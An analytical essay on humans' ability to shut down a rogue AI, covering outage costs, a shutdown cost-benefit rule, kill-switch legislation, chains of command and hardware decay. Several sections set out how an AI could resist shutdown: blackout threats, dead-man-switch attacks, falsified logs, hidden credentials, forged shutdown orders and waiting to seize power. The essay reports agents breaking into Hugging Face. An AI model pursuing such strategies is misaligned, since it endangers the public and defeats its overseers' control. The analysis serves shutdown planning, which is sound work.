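A global Microsoft outage on 12 and 13 November lasted more than 12 hours by one account and more than 24 by another. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase stopped. One estimate put the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, roughly a dollar for each of Microsoft's about 450 million paid business subscriptions. Much of the total loss was presumably uninsured.

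In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

In August 2003 an alarm system failed in an Ohio utility's control room, so the operators didn't notice that their lines were failing, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people. A later study by Anderson and Bell estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, where it lasted a little over a day. At the same rate per person, a blackout of the whole United States would kill very roughly 4,000 people. Deaths would rise quickly if the blackout continued and hospitals ran out of generator fuel and shops ran out of food.

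All of these outages stopped ordinary software, but on 3 September 2026 AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed within about an hour and a half of each other. ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* reports that all three companies fixed their services within two to three hours. The programming tool Cursor also failed because it relies on other companies' models, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Those reports were complaints to a monitoring website, so they indicate how many people noticed the outage but not how much harm it did.

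OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's problems, though some observers suspected that people who had lost access to Grok and Claude had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has established a common cause. A hospital that plans to switch to a rival AI in an emergency should still expect thousands of other organisations to try the same thing at once.

There is less evidence about going without AI for longer. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to do without language models for four working days. The participants postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower quality. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 programmers during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Experienced programmers were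 about as productive as before, and less experienced ones produced more and better work without it. Both studies suggest that people can manage without AI, but programmers relied on it much less in 2023 than they do now, and neither study covers work where a delay could kill someone.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Suppose a shutdown would cause harm C, and the AI might cause a loss L if people left it running. If the shutdown lowers the probability of that loss by Δp, it prevents an expected loss of Δp × L. So it is worth its cost if

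Δp > C ÷ L.

For example, if the shutdown would kill 10,000 people and the AI might kill 10 million, the probability has to fall by more than

10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

By this rule, a shutdown that would cause 10,000 deaths is justified if it lowers the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, but not if it lowers it only to 0.25%. The decision depends on how much the shutdown reduces the risk, not just on how serious the danger is. If the AI had a 5% chance of killing 10 million people, but the shutdown would remove only a hundredth of that risk because copies existed elsewhere, the risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points and the shutdown would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

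The threshold varies enormously with the stakes:

| Deaths from the shutdown | Reduction needed if the AI might kill 10 million | Reduction needed if it might kill all 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.001 points | About 0.000001 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | About 0.0001 points |
| 1 million | 10 points | About 0.01 points |
| 100 million | Never worth it | 1.25 points |

Officials should also compare each measure with the next mildest one, because a drastic shutdown can save more lives than it takes and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that switching off everything would kill 10,000 people and lower the risk of losing 10 million by 0.2 percentage points. That would save an expected 20,000 lives, so it seems worthwhile. But if switching off one data center would kill 100 people and lower the risk by 0.15 points, switching off everything else too would save only another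 5,000 expected lives and kill another 9,900 people.

Gruetzemacher suggests a similar threshold, at which a class of containment measures would be used once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This is simpler to apply, but it leaves out the chance that the measures fail. For the most drastic shutdowns, he also wants extremely high confidence that the danger is real, and he admits that officials may not get it quickly. Under the rule above, officials should sometimes act with much less confidence, especially if they think everyone's life is at stake.

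People would probably hesitate even when a shutdown would, on average, save more lives than it took. The deaths it caused would be nearly certain and would start within hours, while experts would still be arguing about whether the AI was dangerous. In the example with a reduction of 0.1 points, 999 times out of 1,000 whoever ordered the shutdown would cause 10,000 deaths and prevent none. Even in the one case where it worked, nobody could identify the 10 million people it had saved.

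Officials might not know whether an AI was involved. Microsoft had to say that AI agents hadn't caused its November outage, CityNews reports. Officials also might not know how much harm a shutdown would cause, because many companies have never tried one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time.

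Some of this hesitation is reasonable, because nobody can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, let alone measure the tiny reductions in the last column of the table. An official who took those numbers literally could justify frequent shutdowns based only on rumours. The rule is more useful when there is solid evidence of danger, such as an AI that has already locked out its operators. Under the rule, a damaging shutdown can then make sense even if people don't think disaster is likely.

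### When would people believe a threat?

A threat raises the expected harm from a shutdown. Suppose the AI threatens an attack that would kill 50,000 people, and officials think there is a 20% chance that it would follow through. That adds 10,000 expected deaths. In the earlier example, this doubles the expected harm, so the shutdown would have to lower the risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.1. But officials should leave out any deaths that the AI would probably cause later anyway.

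The threat works only if people believe that the AI can cause the harm, would cause it if they attacked, and won't if they hold back. An AI could prove its ability with a short blackout, though that might also show engineers how it got in.

People would have more reason to doubt that the AI would carry out its threat, because attacking a grid it relies on would also harm the AI. If the AI in the leased cluster blacked out the region, its data center would switch to backup generators. The blackout would also stop the network companies and fuel deliveries, and the technicians who maintain the hardware might not come to work. The harm would be smaller if the AI had on-site power or copies in another country. Its most believable threats would be against things that people need and it doesn't, such as medical records or food supplies.

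An AI that expects people to switch it off anyway has less to lose by causing a blackout, but it would usually gain little, because a blackout wouldn't switch it back on. It would have a better reason to attack if the confusion might help other copies escape, or if those copies would later need people to believe their threats.

When victims refuse to pay, some human extortionists carry out their threats and others don't. In May 2021 hackers encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service and demanded about $20 million. The government refused to pay, and within a week the hackers handed over the decryption key, though repairs took about four months. In 2022 the Australian health insurer Medibank also refused to pay a ransom, and the hackers published its customers' medical records. Criminals who plan to extort other companies have a reason to carry out their threats, because they want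 future victims to believe them. An AI with many surviving copies in different places would be in a similar position.

The AI could also make the attack automatic, for example by installing a program that opens the breakers unless it receives a signal from the AI every hour. A shutdown would then trigger the attack even if the AI had nothing to gain, so people could no longer rely on its lack of motive to prevent one.

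Such a program would create problems for the AI too. If it waited only an hour, an ordinary outage could set it off, and the AI would lose its hostage when nobody had tried to shut it down. If it waited two days, it would get through most outages, but people would have two days after a shutdown to find it, disconnect the breakers from the network or send staff to work them by hand. To deter people, the AI would also have to tell them about the program, and they could then start looking for it before shutting the AI down. Automatic execution makes a threat more believable, but also easier to disarm if people have time to search.

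Any open threat also gives people evidence that the AI is dangerous. If officials had disagreed about this, a threat to black out a city would convince most of them. Their estimate of the risk might rise from 0.1% to 10% or more, which could easily outweigh the added harm the AI threatens to cause if it is shut down. If they gave in, the AI could also make the same demand a month later, when it might control more. An AI avoids both problems if it quietly becomes indispensable, because that makes a shutdown more harmful without giving anyone a reason to want one.

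Gruetzemacher argues that the prospect of containment could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but only if the AI expects people to go through with it. An AI that knew a shutdown would leave cities without food might reasonably doubt that people would do it. He therefore thinks that making society better able to survive a shutdown would help deter an AI as well as limit the damage.

### Would a capable AI make a seizure it couldn't hold?

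If an AI takes something and people take it back, that may mostly show that the AI wasn't very capable. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A failed seizure costs the AI a lot, because people shut it down and improve their defences.
2. A capable AI can foresee whether people would take back what it seized.
3. It can afford to wait, and its chances improve as people rely on it more.
4. It will therefore seize nothing openly until it expects to keep it.

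This argument suggests that the seizures people can reverse come from weak systems. That is good news about those seizures, but reversing them would tell people little about their chances against an AI that had waited. The argument doesn't show that every seizure people see comes from a weak system, since a strong AI that expected to win would also act openly.

The second step may fail because an AI can misjudge. It could know a great deal about power grids and still not know whether a particular landlord will answer the phone, or whether a utility has a manual switch that it never wrote about. The number of AI systems matters as well. If 20 systems each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking they could win, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would act too soon is

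1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The first AI to seize resources openly might then be the most overconfident one, which isn't necessarily the weakest. But copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, so 20 copies might be no more likely to act early than one.

The third step assumes that the AI has a future to wait for. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, and Gruetzemacher points out that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of holding what it seizes today. In two years the chance would be 90%, but there is only a 10% chance that the AI will still be running then. Waiting gives it a

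0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%,

chance of success, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably lose. An AI that was certain to be replaced next week might try something with a 1% chance. This would be less likely if it expected its successor to share its goals, since it could then leave the seizure to the successor.

The first step doesn't apply to every AI either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and being caught afterwards mattered little for that goal. Incidents like this fit the idea that visible seizures come from systems that don't plan far ahead, but they can't confirm it, because nobody would have seen an AI that was waiting.

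The argument seems fairly strong for a very capable AI that is confident of its future. It is much weaker for earlier systems. Some of those could be capable enough to do serious damage and hurried enough to try, but people would have a real chance of beating them.

### Stopping one AI may not stop what it started

A shutdown can also fail without any threat or hidden copy, because other people and systems have already acted on the AI's output. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off a model on known machines is often practical and effective, but they distinguish this from stopping the wider process the model is part of.

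Suppose a water company's AI has told a supplier to halve its chlorine deliveries and a contractor to close two treatment works for repairs before engineers switch it off. The supplier's own software has sold the spare chlorine to someone else, and the contractor has taken the pumps apart. The AI controls neither company, and both are following what looked like a normal instruction. Switching off the AI prevents further bad instructions, but the engineers still have to find and reverse the two it has already given.

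A shutdown is harder when no single AI is in charge. A hospital, an insurer and a staffing agency might each use a different system, and each system might react to the others' decisions. If together they started sending nurses away from the busiest wards, the hospital could switch off its own system, but the other two would keep running and might make worse decisions without the information it supplied. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to each other. Jackson (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, and expects fast-acting AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life.

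Ordinary technical failures can already disrupt essential services. CityNews reports that on 13 November 2026 a routine router replacement at America's aviation regulator overloaded its network and led to the longest nationwide ban on take-offs in 25 years.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that backup copies of a system, which keep a service going when one copy stops, can also keep a harmful process going. They think a process spread across organisations can still be controlled if the organisations can isolate their systems from each other and coordinate a shutdown. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often organisations could do this in practice.

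Coordination would be difficult partly because, if only one organization switches off its AI, that organization bears the disruption and the process continues. The hospital, the insurer and the agency may therefore each wait for the others to go first, even if all three would be better off switching off together.

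## Who could order a shutdown, and would they do it in time?

A government that wanted to stop a rogue AI would usually need a private company to do it, because companies run most of the models, cloud services, networks and data centers. A willing company can sometimes act within minutes. If the company refuses or doesn't believe there is a problem, American officials have no quick and clearly lawful way to force it. In early December 2026, bills that would give them one were still pending in Congress.

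### Six steps, with different people in charge

A group led by Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, describes who would have to carry out each of its six escalating responses and why each might fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
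| Disconnect it from the network or cancel its credentials, voluntarily | The developer or the cloud company | The AI has accounts and passwords that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
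| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the landlord | Many companies have to act, they may miss a path, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues say there are signs that agents under test can get around monitoring, and that agents have already used credentials their operators didn't know about. So the first two steps may be unreliable even against today's systems.

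Grid disconnection matters only if the earlier steps fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it might have no means of stopping the AI. The AI might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures aren't independent, because a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge. All four are therefore more likely to happen together than if they were independent, when a 10% chance of each would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of all four.

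In the report's main example, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a shared data center. The license controls what the firm may build and sell, but the developer can't operate or switch off the resulting agent. The firm could switch it off, but the agent's logs are false, so the firm sees no reason to. Meanwhile, the agent breaks into utilities and hospital systems and adapts faster than their defenders.

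The landlord in this example could still disconnect the racks, and hosting contracts commonly let a landlord suspend a customer that is attacking other people. But the landlord would have to believe strangers over a paying customer whose own records look normal, and the customer might sue if the strangers were wrong. A court order would compel the landlord to act and protect it against such a suit.

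### Why the law is slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if cutting the power were the only way to stop an AI, neither federal nor state officials "could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News explains that grid rules don't cover suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or events inside a computing site that endanger people thousands of miles away.

Existing emergency powers mostly serve purposes other than shutting down an AI. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary keep electricity flowing during a shortage by ordering power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

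Realistically, the government would therefore have to go through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side first. But the government would need legal grounds, evidence and the name of the right company. Even if it got an order within 24 hours, an AI with a one-gigabit connection could have sent ten copies of a terabyte of weights to other machines by then.

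Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including trouble finding the machines, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution is responsible. Their conclusion is about what American officials could legally do, and they accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were in danger. A utility might also cut the power because it trusted the officials asking, and leave the legal questions until afterwards. The law is probably the biggest obstacle when the AI is dangerous enough to stop but the threat is not so severe that everyone would ignore the rules.

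### Finding the company that can act

At a refinery, one company usually owns both the dangerous process and the emergency shutdown system, but with AI these often belong to different companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner" and notes that this may not be the developer.

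Each owner can also choose how much to cut off. A network company can block one internet address or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Before giving an order, an official therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to reach them. Someone then has to check that the measure worked.

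Feldgoise and colleagues think different incidents will need different switches. If a criminal is misusing a model through its developer's service, the developer can block the account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to act together. Hugging Face and OpenAI had trouble doing this in July 2026, because at first neither knew that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

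### When Anthropic disabled its own models

The closest thing so far to a government shutdown of leading AI models is probably a 2026 US export-control order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos and Fable, for everyone. Wrong Speak Publishing's *AI Hubris*, an opinion newsletter, reports that officials feared foreign adversaries could use the models for cyber operations, and that the restrictions were meant to last while people sorted out the policy questions.

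The case shows that a government can get a leading model switched off without sending anyone to a data center. If the company runs the model on servers it controls, the shutdown can cut off users in every country at once. But such an order can also affect many people it wasn't aimed at. The officials were worried about adversaries, and ordinary customers lost access too.

This case is much weaker evidence of how people would stop a rogue AI. Anthropic was willing to obey and knew where it was running the models, and there is no sign that the models resisted. The officials were worried about what people might do with the models, so it didn't matter if the weights stayed on Anthropic's drives. If somebody had stolen a copy, an order to Anthropic wouldn't have stopped that copy from running.

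### Would officials agree on who was attacking?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, gives some idea of how a government might decide. In all four runs, Smith and colleagues modelled the group of players on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments prepare advice for the president.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. If officials blamed China, for example, they might attack Chinese networks in return and keep their evidence secret. If they blamed a rogue AI, they would probably want to give China the evidence so that both countries could look for copies of it. It would be very hard to do this a day after attacking Chinese networks.

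Many of the players thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real incidents, because the scenario had already spread the agents across a great many systems. The finding about attribution seems more general, since officials would have to decide whom to blame even if the attack was small. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the Hugging Face attackers, even though it had much better records than an outside government would have.

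Officials might save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning, in which analysts list the events that would probably come before an attack and then watch for them. A list for AI might include an agent renting servers under a false name, altering its logs, or sending its weights to an outside machine. If officials had decided beforehand that any two of these justified disconnecting a cluster, they wouldn't have to debate it during the emergency. An AI that knew the list could try to avoid everything on it, but that would limit what it could do.

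### Reasons to hesitate

The first people to see the evidence will often work for a company that makes money from the AI. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model loses about $55 million for each day the model is off. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how companies dismissed signs that their models were planning to steal their own weights, for instance by deciding that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. These explanations may have been right in some cases, but the companies judging them stood to lose money if they were wrong.

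An AI could make people hesitate more. It could tell a hospital's managers, perhaps truthfully, that switching it off would endanger patients. It could send investigators evidence pointing to a foreign government, or persuade an engineer that the alarm came from a faulty sensor. It could also use impersonation to cancel a shutdown order, much as criminals in early 2024 used faked video of senior colleagues to get an employee of the engineering company Arup to transfer about $25 million. If the order needed every signature, the AI might have to fool only one person.

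Paul Christiano, who described the strategy-stealing assumption, has since given a much gloomier assessment. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks AI systems could have advantages in politics and persuasion, as well as in hacking, robots and new weapons. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to stop when it matters more. The 50% is one person's judgement, but he used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices.

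Letting software make the decision could avoid human hesitation. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. That could save hours on OpenAI's own servers, where Control Room can already stop a job once somebody gives the order. An AI might respond by causing false alarms until the staff got tired of them and turned the procedure off.

### The laws people have proposed

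The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutdowns most directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in certain emergencies. The company would disable or slow down the technical processes that the AI relies on, rather than use a physical switch, according to DW.

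Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

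That penalty adds up to

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year.

A company that earns more from a model than the amount of the fine would lose more money by switching the model off than by paying the fine, although it would also have to consider lawsuits, its reputation and the danger itself.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that came just before it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others, and the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The reporting deadline also seems long, since the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access.

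The bill might not help much with the agent on leased machines either. The mid-sized firm probably doesn't earn $500 million a year from the agent. The original developer might meet both tests, but it can't switch off that particular agent. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it is still unclear even who makes the decision, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

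Several other bills would give officials related powers. Kyler (2026) summarises the main ones in *Legislation to control AI is promising* but doubts that such safeguards would work against deceptive systems.

| Proposal | What it would do about a rogue AI | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
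| FRONTIER Act | Let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models | Introduced in the House, with changes under discussion |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST set standards for tracking and controlling agents that work without supervision | Proposed in the House |
| California's executive order of 18 September | Advance the creation of a kill switch | Issued by Governor Gavin Newsom |

Congress has other proposals for a shutdown power, including the AI Emergency Button Act. Halting deployment, as in the FRONTIER Act, would keep a company from offering a model to more customers but wouldn't by itself stop an escaped copy. California's order is already in force, but it probably can't do as much as a new law because a governor's order mainly directs the state's own agencies. The British government has so far refused to take a shutdown power.

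Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it expires and its supporters have to introduce it again in the next Congress. That Congress would be more favourable, because the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. But President Trump can still veto what Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because the two parties will share power.

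### Machines under another government

An American law could affect computers in many countries, because American companies run many of the world's largest cloud services. An order to one of these companies might stop an AI within minutes, even in the company's data centers in Europe or Asia. But the order wouldn't bind a Chinese cloud company, or a small firm renting out a few racks of servers in a country that distrusts the United States.

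*Un-unpluggability*, the post that grew out of the meeting at the British foreign ministry, treats the difficulty of unplugging an AI as dependent on its surroundings. A copy that could easily be stopped in Virginia might be almost impossible to stop in a country whose government refuses to help. That government might think the Americans were exaggerating the danger to hurt a competitor. It might also be earning money from the AI or hoping to learn from it.

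Governments friendly to the United States also have reason to worry if American officials can switch off the AI their hospitals use. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, according to press reports. Microsoft said it never stopped providing services to the court. Even so, the case added to European interest in buying computing services from companies outside American control. If more countries do this, a single order will be able to shut down fewer of the world's machines.

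### Who might misuse the power?

Governments already misuse the power to shut down networks, as Uganda's and Iran's did in 2026. A government that could switch off AI systems might invent an emergency to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. Public fear of AI could make that easier. Frazier cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

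A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* argues that people can abuse the power to stop a model if it is too concentrated, and that it is useless in a crisis if it is spread too widely. The size of this trade-off depends partly on how many people have to agree. Suppose there are five officials. Each has an 80% chance of approving a shutdown that is needed and a 5% chance of approving one that isn't. If they decide independently, the results are:

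| Approvals required | Chance that a needed shutdown goes ahead | Chance that an unneeded one goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the five | More than 99.9% | 23% |
| Two of the five | 99% | 2% |
| Three of the five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | Almost none |

Requiring approval from two or three of the five officials prevents most abuse and does little to hinder a shutdown in an emergency, while requiring all five would usually block a shutdown that was needed. But this depends on the officials being independent. If they all rely on the same falsified logs, an AI can mislead them all at once, and if one president appointed them all, they may approve whatever the president wants. It would help if they came from different institutions and had separate sources of information.

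*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the switch would bring about the disaster. That seems too strong as a general claim, but a switch could do great damage if misused. Hackers could use one to shut down AI systems that run essential services. A rogue AI could forge a shutdown order against the systems that people were using to hunt for it, and the companies running those systems might obey because the law punished delay.

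Companies could reduce this danger by phoning a known official to confirm each order, which would take a few minutes. Time limits are harder to get right. If an order lapses after two days unless a judge renews it, a government can't quietly keep a critic's systems switched off for months. But a rogue AI could then wait out the two days, and its lawyers, or those of a company unknowingly protecting it, could argue against renewal.

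## How long will AI hardware depend on human labour?

People could also weaken a rogue AI by refusing to maintain its machines or supply new ones. This is slower than any method described so far, and usually worse, because anyone who can keep technicians out of a building can normally send one in to switch the servers off. Refusal matters most when people can't get in, such as when a foreign government is protecting the site. That government would have its own technicians, but it might still need to import parts and chips.

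If an AI's hardware would wear out a few years after people stopped working on it, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and working.

### What technicians do

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. When monitoring software detects a fault, it takes the machine out of service for many hours of tests. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, so an AI model works out which ones are probably faulty and recommends a repair. A technician carries out the repair, and the machine goes through the tests again. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. The model has reduced the time machines spend out of service by 16% to 18%, but people still do the physical work.

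Some repairs only involve unplugging a part and plugging it back in, but others are harder. RDP, a company that sells data-center hardware in India, says that the trays in liquid-cooled racks weigh 30 to 60 kilograms, and that technicians have to check for leaks after every repair. If a replacement tray has to clear customs, a four-hour repair can turn into a two-week outage. Other staff clean filters, treat the cooling water and service the generators.

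An AI could handle many faults without human help. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 chips at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Software accounted for 46% of the tickets, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for 13%. Even a hardware fault doesn't always need a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance.

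### How fast a cluster would decay

Published failure rates are hard to compare because they count different things. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate for its AI clusters and says many of the failures needed repairs by the vendor. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's rates for network equipment. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues recorded the interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 chips at Meta. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built 16 servers from second-hand parts, including 128 old Nvidia chips, and ran them for a year. The storage company Backblaze publishes failure rates for its hard drives.

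| Equipment | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| IBM's AI clusters | 2% to 5% a month |
| The 16 second-hand servers | 8 parts replaced in a year |
| Meta's training job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them from hardware |
| Alibaba's links from servers to rack switches | 0.057% a month |
| Alibaba's rack switches | 0.051% a month |
| Backblaze's hard drives | About 1.6% in 2024 |

Most interruptions can be fixed without replacing hardware. In the second-hand cluster, resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight required five new processors, two network cards and only one AI chip. Cao and colleagues divide these eight failures by the number of AI chips to get an annual failure rate of about 6.25%. But one broken part can stop a whole server, and eight failures in 16 servers is about 4% of servers a month, which is within IBM's range.

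AI chips may last longer than people often assume. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim that they last at most three years to an anonymous source quoted by a pseudonymous investor. It also cites Titan, an American supercomputer where more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled positions survived for three years. Today's chips draw more power, so they might not last as long.

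Suppose nobody repairs the leased cluster, which has 38 servers, and a share m of the working servers breaks down each month. After t months, the number still working is

38 × (1 − m)^t.

| Time without repairs | Servers left if 2% fail each month | Servers left if 5% fail each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 30 | 21 |
| 2 years | 23 | 11 |
| 3 years | 18 | 6 |
| 5 years | 11 | 2 |
| 10 years | 3 | Probably none |

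One server is just large enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K2, so the AI could still be running after five years, though with far fewer copies. Its stored weights would probably last longer. If 1.6% of drives failed each year, the chance of three drives all failing within ten years would be about 0.3%. The real chance is higher because old drives fail more often, but withholding maintenance is still a poor way to eradicate an AI.

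The cluster would lose one or two servers a month, so a single technician with spare parts could keep it going by visiting every few weeks. A gigawatt campus with 75,000 such servers would lose 1,500 to 3,750 a month, and replacing them would take a large workforce. If workers refused to do repairs, they would therefore do more damage to a large operation than to a small one. But even the campus would have more than half its servers left after a year without replacements.

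These estimates leave out equipment that many servers share, which may well fail first. Suppose a site needs three of its four chillers at full load, and that without maintenance each chiller breaks down after two years on average, independently of the others. The first breakdown would come after about six months and the second about eight months later, so the site could run at full load for about 14 months. If the AI reduced the load until one chiller was enough, it would have cooling for about 50 months. In practice, dirty water or clogged filters could disable several chillers at about the same time.

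Servers can fail less often in a data center designed to run without people. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed one off the Orkney islands in Scotland for two years. Fewer than ten of its 855 servers failed, about an eighth of the rate for a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen in the container helped, along with having nobody inside to bump into things. But these were ordinary servers, which produce much less heat than AI servers, and the sea cooled them.

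Training is more fragile than inference because thousands of chips have to work in step, and one failure can stop them all. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a run on 100,000 chips. Meta's software can replace a faulty server with a spare, so an unattended training run could continue until it ran out of spares. Meta's 2024 run took the equivalent of about 80 days on 2,000 servers. At IBM's rates, 5% to 13% of the servers would break down in that time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large systems already need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. A cluster with enough spares might therefore finish training a successor before the lack of repairs stopped it.

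### What robots can do in a data center

Meta is testing robots that can swap network cables, restart servers, reseat parts and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes one of the simplest robots, a mechanical finger that presses power buttons. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* reports that robots already move heavy racks at Meta sites in Iowa and Virginia, but that Meta's inventory robots reportedly struggle to get around corners.

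One Meta employee estimated that a cable-swapping robot could do up to 80% of some colleagues' work. This estimate is the source of headlines that robots could take over up to 80% of technicians' work. Techstrong IT reports that Meta's robots still need human supervision and can be slower than technicians.

Other companies use robots for narrower jobs. Google has tested them for handling hard drives, according to Datacenter Dynamics. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) describes four-legged robots that look for leaks and overheating equipment and alert the staff when they find a problem.

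Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, but few exist so far. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Factories had about 4.66 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, and the International Federation of Robotics expected them to install another 575,000 in 2025. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a few movements.

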